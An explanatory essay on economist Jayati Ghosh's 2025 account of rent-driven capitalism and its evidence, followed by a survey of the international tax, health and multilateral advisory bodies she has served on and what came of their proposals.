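If GDP counts whatever people pay for, it also counts money that a firm collects because it controls something others need. In 2025 Ghosh put such payments at the centre of a general account of capitalism. She presented it on 29 April at the New School for Social Research in New York, in a lecture in memory of the economist Robert Heilbroner. Monthly Review published it in its September issue, and the Indian magazine Janata Weekly republished it in full as *Power, Control, Inequality and Democracy in the Twenty-First Century*.

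Her idea of rent-driven capitalism extends absolute rent, the subject of her early work on land, from landlords to large companies. In this kind of capitalism, large firms gain more from control and legal privilege than from producing better or more. Katharina Pistor, a legal scholar, had argued that law created capital by deciding what people can own and defend in court. Ghosh therefore thinks that governments have been as active as ever over the past few decades, but increasingly on behalf of large firms, and that it is wrong to describe the period as a retreat of the state.

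Patents are an example of this process. Suppose a pill costs 1 dollar to make. It might sell for a little over 1 dollar if several companies compete, but a company with the sole legal right to make it may charge 10. The usual defence is that the extra 9 dollars pay for research that nobody would otherwise do. Ghosh answers that the public has often paid for much of the research already, as with Covid-19 vaccines. The company can then use part of the extra money to lobby for longer or broader patents. She argues that American intellectual property rules were already among the strictest in the world, and that trade agreements have since spread them to most other countries.

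Her other main example is finance. When a government cuts public services or moves pensions into the market, people have to borrow, insure themselves or invest, and a financial firm takes a fee each time. Deregulation also allowed speculation in food and fuel, which Ghosh blames for sharp price swings in 2007-2009 and 2022-2023. Tax rules let large firms keep more of their gains.

As rents grow, a larger share of income goes to the owners of a few firms and a smaller share to wages. Workers have less to spend, so other firms have less reason to expand, much as in Kalecki's model. And a company that can raise its profits by extending a patent has less need to build a factory. Ghosh thinks this is why inequality has risen while investment and growth have slowed. The rents also buy political influence, which produces laws more favourable to these firms and, she argues, leaves ordinary citizens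 with less say.

Her evidence begins with a McKinsey study of the world's 4,000 largest companies, excluding banks, insurers and property firms.

| Profits, billion dollars | 2005-2009 | 2015-2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 214 | 417 |
| Europe | 145 | 115 |
| Rest of the world | 73 | 12 |

The largest 500 of these companies increased their share of the profits from 82 to 97 per cent, although their share of sales fell from 61 to 60 per cent. So they did not become more profitable simply by selling more than their rivals. Ghosh then points out that China invests more than 40 per cent of its GDP, around twice the American rate, yet its large companies are all in the bottom row of the table. She concludes that high profits do not lead to high investment.

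The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because McKinsey measured economic profit, which is what remains after subtracting a normal return on the capital a company uses. If investors expect a return of 8 per cent, a company that earns 10 million dollars on 50 million of capital has an economic profit of 6 million. A company that earns the same amount but has built more factories, and so uses 125 million of capital, has an economic profit of zero. Because heavy investment directly lowers economic profit, Chinese firms would tend to rank low on this measure even if rents had nothing to do with it. China also differs from the United States in many other ways, including the state's power to direct private investment, which Ghosh acknowledges.

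She gets closer to measuring rent with a 2017 study by the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD. Its economists took the median rate of return on assets as normal and called anything above it surplus profit. If the median is 6 per cent, a company with assets of 1 billion dollars should earn 60 million. If it earns 100 million, the other 40 million is surplus. By 2009-2015, surplus made up 40 per cent of the profits of the top 100 firms, and the share had been growing. UNCTAD wrote that a growing gap pointed to forces that may turn temporary surpluses into rents, while Ghosh concluded that they already were rents.

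Her argument is most open to challenge here. A company can earn more than the median because the law protects it from competition, or because it makes a better product at lower cost, and the surplus looks the same in the accounts either way. David Autor and his colleagues, whom Ghosh cites, describe "superstar" firms that win most of the sales in their industries. Such firms tend to pay out less of their income in wages, so their growth could lower labour's share without any change in the law. Some industries also favour a single large firm because each additional user makes a network more valuable to the others.

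Ghosh accepts that technology matters in some industries but thinks legal barriers are possibly more important. She has some support from Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019), who linked growing concentration in American industry since 2000 with higher prices, lower investment and slower productivity growth. If the largest firms were winning only because they were more efficient, prices should have fallen and productivity should have risen. Market power has therefore probably grown, but firms can gain it without help from the law. Showing that legal privilege was responsible would require comparing profits before and after particular rule changes. Ghosh's case is strongest for medicines, where patents plainly keep competitors out, and weaker for large firms in general.

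Matthew Rognlie, another economist she cites, found that the long-term rise in capital's net share of income in large rich countries came entirely from housing. Ghosh replies that housing can be scarce because governments build too little of it or restrict cheaper homes. That may well be true, but the rent then goes to owners of houses and land, many of which are not large companies.

She would eventually like to move beyond capitalism, but thinks the necessary changes cannot wait for that. She wants governments to reduce economic rents by regulating markets, widening access to knowledge and protecting wages, and to tax large firms and very rich people on the rents that remain. She doubts that governments will do any of this without mass pressure.

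### Digital firms and artificial intelligence

In March 2020 Ghosh planned to study how digital technologies affect developing countries, but she left digital technologies and data out of the 2025 lecture because, she said, Yanis Varoufakis and others had already covered them well. Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, argues that the owners of the big technology companies have become something like feudal lords. Ghosh thinks her account is similar in some respects but applies to many more industries. In the McKinsey study, technology and media accounted for only about 39 per cent of the increase in North American economic profit, and much of the rest came from advanced manufacturing, medicine and travel.

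In the lecture, she said that "Big Data" and drug companies are among the sectors with the highest excess profits because both depend on private control of knowledge. She also warned that large investors, often from digital companies, want new legal jurisdictions with fewer restrictions on business and weaker rights for workers. The Macroscan website lists ten articles under her name from October 2024 to February 2026, some co-written, and none has artificial intelligence in its title.

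## Which international bodies has she advised, and what came of their proposals?

Ghosh has served on at least eight international boards and commissions. Most of their sponsors had to persuade many governments to act on the advice, unlike the state government that appointed her farmers' commission in 2004, which could act on it directly. Ghosh told Morgan in 2022 that the bodies she then sat on all worked from the principle that the economy should serve society and stay within the planet's limits. The bodies often made similar proposals, and the one on corporate tax has the longest track record.

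### ICRICT and the taxing of multinationals

The Independent Commission for the Reform of International Corporate Taxation (ICRICT) is a private group. Trade unions, development charities and other campaigners set it up, according to the tax news site Regfollower. ICRICT's *Expert Global Commission Responds to One-Sided Tax Debate* (2015) announced its first meeting, held in New York that March under José Antonio Ocampo, a former UN under-secretary-general. ICRICT discloses that its funders have included ActionAid and the Open Society Foundation.

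Ghosh joined ICRICT as an ordinary member alongside Wayne Swan, a former Australian treasurer, according to Austaxpolicy's *Wayne Swan, Australian Former Treasurer, Joins Independent Commission*. The Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz was already a member. Ghosh and Stiglitz became co-chairs in September 2022, replacing Ocampo, who had left that year to become Colombia's finance minister. In ICRICT's *Leading Economists Jayati Ghosh and Joseph E. Stiglitz are appointed new co-chairs*, she said she had joined to end the "scandal" of companies and wealthy people profiting from global crises without paying their fair share of tax.

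ICRICT's main target is profit shifting. A multinational is legally a group of separate companies, and governments usually tax each company on its own profit. Since the companies trade with one another, the multinational can set prices that move profit to low-tax countries. Under the rules, it must charge what unrelated companies would charge, but nobody else sells the same brand name or patent, so there is often no market price for comparison.

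Suppose a multinational makes shoes in one country and sells most of them in another. It makes a profit of 50 million dollars in each country, and both tax profit at 30 per cent, so it owes 30 million. It then moves its brand name to a subsidiary in a tax haven that charges no tax. The subsidiary employs nobody, but it bills the factory and the shops 40 million each for using the name. The factory and the shops now report profits of 10 million each, the subsidiary reports 80 million, and the multinational's tax falls to 6 million.

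Under unitary taxation, governments would ignore those internal bills. They would treat the multinational as one firm with a profit of 100 million and divide that profit by a formula. ICRICT's *G20/OECD Inclusive Framework tax deal* (2021) proposes a formula based on employment, sales and assets. If the three count equally, the shoe company's profit might divide like this:

| Share of worldwide total | Factory country | Sales country | Haven |
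|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Sales | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Assets | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Share of profit (average) | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Each country would tax 50 million at 30 per cent and collect 15 million, as it did before the brand name moved.

The choice of formula matters as much as the principle. If the formula counted only sales, the factory country could tax 10 million and would collect 3 million, the same amount that profit shifting had left it. Countries with many workers and few rich consumers therefore have good reason to insist that the formula count employment. A multinational could still move its real factories and staff to countries with low tax rates, so ICRICT also wants a global minimum tax.

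Poorer countries have the most at stake. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) cites an estimate that governments lose 480 billion dollars a year to tax abuse, including 311 billion from multinationals shifting profits. Lower-income countries lose only 47 billion of the total, but that equals 49 per cent of their public health budgets, compared with 9 per cent in rich countries.

### The 15 per cent minimum tax

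ICRICT called for a global minimum tax in its first recommendations. In 2021 governments agreed on one through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The deal had two parts. Pillar One would let the countries where customers live tax some of the profits of the largest multinationals. Pillar Two set a minimum tax of 15 per cent, lower than the 25 per cent ICRICT wanted.

If the shoe company has its head office in the sales country, that country could collect 12 million dollars on the haven's 80 million at the 15 per cent rate, or 20 million at 25 per cent. The haven could collect this money itself by introducing its own minimum tax. The factory country would still collect only 3 million, but it would gain indirectly if the company shifted less profit. The company would have less reason to shift profit because each dollar moved to the haven would save 15 cents in tax at the 15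 per cent rate, or 5 cents at 25 per cent, instead of 30.

ICRICT published revenue estimates in July 2021. A minimum tax rate of 15 per cent would bring the European Union about 50 billion euros a year, a 21 per cent rate 100 billion, and a 25 per cent rate 170 billion. These estimates came from a research centre run by Gabriel Zucman, an ICRICT commissioner. Moving from 15 to 25 per cent would raise almost 17 billion dollars more for the 38 poorest countries with data, home to nearly two-fifths of the world's people, and about 120 billion euros more for the EU. On these figures, a higher rate alone would mostly help rich countries, which strengthens ICRICT's case for also dividing profits by formula.

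Supporters could point to the deal's breadth, since 130 jurisdictions with more than 90 per cent of the world's GDP had joined by July 2021 (OECD, 2021). Tax Research UK's *It's time to celebrate a global tax deal* (2021) welcomed it for treating corporate groups as a whole, attacking tax havens and using a formula to allocate some profits. The first and third of these features came directly from unitary taxation. Martín Guzmán, an ICRICT commissioner who was Argentina's finance minister when it signed, said in ICRICT (2022) that his government had preferred an insufficient agreement to none.

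ICRICT feared that the 15 per cent minimum would become the normal rate and pull higher rates down. But there was no minimum before the deal, so this fear is a better argument for raising the rate than for rejecting the agreement. ICRICT came close to that position in December 2022, when it welcomed the EU's decision to adopt the minimum as a first step. Ghosh said the decision showed that "when the political will exists, anything is possible", and asked for a much higher rate.

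Governments have since weakened the deal. On 5 January 2026 the OECD released an arrangement that exempts multinationals with American parent companies from the two main rules for collecting the minimum tax abroad, according to EY (2026). One rule lets a parent company's home country tax its subsidiaries' undertaxed profits, and the other lets other countries collect the tax if the home country does not. The companies are exempt because the United States has its own minimum tax rules. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, call the result flawed but better than abandoning the tax. Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* adds that from 2027 multinationals everywhere can use a simpler calculation.

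### The UN tax talks

Ghosh also objected to where governments had negotiated the deal. In the same December 2022 statement, she called the OECD a "club of rich countries" and backed African governments' efforts to move the debate to the UN. The African Group, led by Nigeria, had just won a General Assembly resolution to that effect. Stiglitz and Ghosh (2023) then wrote to the UN on ICRICT's behalf, urging it to work towards a tax convention. They also wanted the talks to cover wealth taxes and registers of assets, and offered the commission's technical help.

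Bajpai reports that negotiators are meeting in Nairobi from 30 November to 10 December 2026 and, after three more sessions, are due to send a convention and two protocols to the General Assembly in September 2027. Only eight countries voted against the terms of reference, but they included the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. Fabricius (2026) notes in *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax* that the Trump administration quit the negotiations in 2025.

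The dispute over Article 5 of the draft comes closest to ICRICT's concerns. Under the July text, taxing rights would reflect each country's "real economic contribution", including where value is created, where markets and users are, "and" where companies earn revenue. At the August session, India objected that "and" might require a country to pass every test, according to Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026). The country where the shoe company has its factory might then fail for lack of customers. India wanted "or" instead. Denmark, Norway, Singapore and China had the opposite concern, that several countries would tax the same income.

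A common formula would meet both concerns, since every country with real activity would get a share and the shares would add up to 100 per cent. But the July draft did not include one. Tax Justice Network's *Submission to Workstream 1 on Zero draft text* (2026) asked negotiators to add a paragraph treating each multinational as a single business. Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) also listed fair taxation of multinationals among the missing elements, and warned that both draft protocols relied heavily on the existing system of pricing trade within companies.

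Governments are also divided over how far a convention should change existing rules. EU countries want it to complement those rules, while Kenya said governments were meeting because the rules had proved neither inclusive nor fair. An earlier draft of Article 5 would have required countries to renegotiate tax treaties that conflicted with it. The African Group argued that without this requirement, the article no longer committed anyone to anything. Negotiators published a revised draft on 16 November, but several of the most important questions remained open, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*.

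A convention could still matter even if it did not settle how to divide profits. Logan Wort, a former head of the African Tax Administration Forum, told Fabricius that its main purpose was to decide who makes the rules. African countries would move "from a body where we had a seat and no vote" to one where they had both. Wort thought this would matter little unless countries could take later decisions by majority, the convention automatically overrode conflicting treaties, and African governments could tax services sold remotely from abroad. A formula for sharing profits would probably have to come later, through the same process.

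### Effective multilateralism

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism to propose better ways for countries to govern shared problems. Its chairs were Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden. Ghosh joined in March 2022. In Ghosh and Morgan, she described consultations on finance, public health, climate, digital governance and the needs of future generations. The board was preparing for a UN summit that was planned for 2023 but took place in September 2024.

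The board published its report, *A Breakthrough for People and Planet*, in April 2023. It proposed six broad shifts, covering trust in the UN, the environment, finance, digital technology and data, collective security, and emerging risks. At the 2024 summit, governments adopted the Pact for the Future, which addresses many of the same issues but usually commits them to less than the board proposed.

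The board wanted a conference to review the UN Charter, focused on reforming the Security Council. In the Pact, governments agreed to enlarge the Council and give priority to correcting Africa's under-representation, but they did not call the conference or settle how many seats to add or what to do about the veto.

On finance, the board wanted developing countries to have more say in the IMF and the World Bank. Governments endorsed that aim in the Pact, but the institutions' shareholders have to change how votes are distributed, and rich countries hold most of the votes. Ghosh told Pérez Caldentey and Torres in 2025 that most people involved knew which reforms were necessary, but that the countries in control would not allow them.

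The board proposed a global commission on just and sustainable digitalization. Governments instead agreed, in a Global Digital Compact attached to the Pact, to create an international scientific panel on artificial intelligence and hold a regular global dialogue on governing it. Those two ideas came more from a separate advisory body on AI that Guterres appointed in 2023. Guterres had also put forward many of the Pact's themes in 2021, before the board existed, so similarities between the Pact and the board's proposals do not show that the board influenced it.

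### Health for all

The World Health Organization (WHO) created its Council on the Economics of Health for All during the pandemic, chaired by the economist Mariana Mazzucato. Ghosh joined in 2021. All the council's members were women. They wanted whole governments, including finance and industry ministries, to take responsibility for health, and they divided the work into four themes.

The council's first theme was measurement. Ghosh had explained to Morgan that GDP can mislead because, where people pay privately for treatment, pollution and road accidents raise it by sending more people to hospital. The council wanted governments to value health itself and the work that sustains it. The second theme was capacity, meaning public agencies' ability to do their jobs without handing them to contractors. The third was finance, where the council argued that governments should treat health spending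 as a long-term investment instead of a cost to contain.

The last theme was innovation, including companies' control of medicines developed with public money, a subject Ghosh also took up in her work on rent. A government can require a company to share its technology or keep prices low as a condition of research funding. It has to set these conditions before paying, because it has little leverage once the company owns the patent.

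The council published its final report, *Health for All: Transforming Economies to Deliver What Matters*, in May 2023. A year later, at the World Health Assembly, WHO's member states adopted a resolution on the economics of health for all. This gave the council's approach a formal place in WHO's work, which few advisory reports achieve. But the resolution does not require governments to spend more or change their patent rules. The council most needed to persuade finance ministries, which do not usually set policy at a health assembly.

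### Her other boards

Since 2018 Ghosh has also sat on the UN High-Level Advisory Board on Economic and Social Affairs. This board, which is separate from the one on multilateralism, advises the UN's economic and social department. In 2022 its members published proposals on employment, finance, inequality, the environment, technology and ageing. Ghosh thought one of their most important arguments was that governments should stop relying on GDP and track a small set of indicators.

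She suggested assessing the labour market by multiplying the median wage by the employment rate. If the median wage in a country is 10,000 rupees a month and 60 per cent of adults have jobs, the indicator is 6,000. If many of the worst-paid workers then lose their jobs, the median wage among those still working might rise to 11,000 while employment falls to 50 per cent. Wage statistics would show a 10 per cent improvement, but the indicator would fall to 5,500.

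The indicator is simple and addresses a flaw in wage statistics. It is harder to use in a country like India, where many informal workers are self-employed and have no wage to report. It also leaves out unpaid work, so Ghosh wanted governments to publish time-use figures for women and men alongside it. The other indicators would cover nutrition and the environment, ideally with a measure of inequality for each. In the Pact for the Future, governments asked Guterres to appoint an expert group on measures of progress beyond GDP, though economists had been calling for such measures long before this board did.

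Ghosh was also a member of the Transformational Economics Commission of the Club of Rome, a private association best known for its 1972 warning about the limits to growth. In September 2022 the commission's work led to a book, *Earth for All*, which called for five "turnarounds": ending poverty, reducing inequality, empowering women, transforming food systems and electrifying almost everything. Ghosh told Morgan that the necessary policies were "all eminently doable" with enough political will. She blamed the lack of political will on short-term politics and corporate lobbying, which a book can do little to change.

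Two further commissions reported in 2025. One was the Jubilee debt commission, which Pope Francis created and Stiglitz led. Its June report proposed faster and deeper relief for countries that cannot pay their debts, and an end to rescue loans that mainly repay private creditors. Days later, governments at a UN conference on financing development in Seville agreed on the Sevilla Commitment, which Ghosh thought was reasonably good on tax but weaker on government debt.

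President Cyril Ramaphosa set up the other, a committee of experts on global inequality, during South Africa's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Stiglitz chaired this one too. In November 2025 it recommended a permanent international panel to assess the evidence on inequality for governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for global warming. The United States boycotted that month's G20 summit in Johannesburg and took over the presidency in December, so the idea was unlikely to be pursued through the G20.

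Ghosh has also served on the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), which the WHO and the World Bank created in 2018 to assess how ready the world is for health emergencies. The board monitors what governments do, so its reports are more warnings than proposals for a treaty or a tax.

### From documents to coalitions

By July 2025 Ghosh had grown impatient with this kind of work, though she was still on the Economic and Social Affairs board. She told Pérez Caldentey and Torres that board members too often spent their energy arguing over every phrase, trying to make more progressive a document that few people then read and that "disappears into cyberspace".

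She had become more interested in small groups of countries that were willing to act together. She said three earlier UN agreements on financing development had not made a huge difference. But at Seville the Spanish government had also created a platform for such coalitions, with more than 130 initiatives. Brazil, South Africa, Spain and Chile launched one on taxing the extremely wealthy. Ghosh also wanted indebted countries to tell one another what terms creditors had offered and how they had negotiated.

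Sharing that information needs nobody else's permission and could help a debtor in its next negotiation. Taxing the very rich through a coalition is harder because they can move assets to countries outside it. The coalition therefore needs either many members or a tax that still applies to people who leave. Ghosh expected results over the medium term, as groups like these gradually shifted the balance of power.
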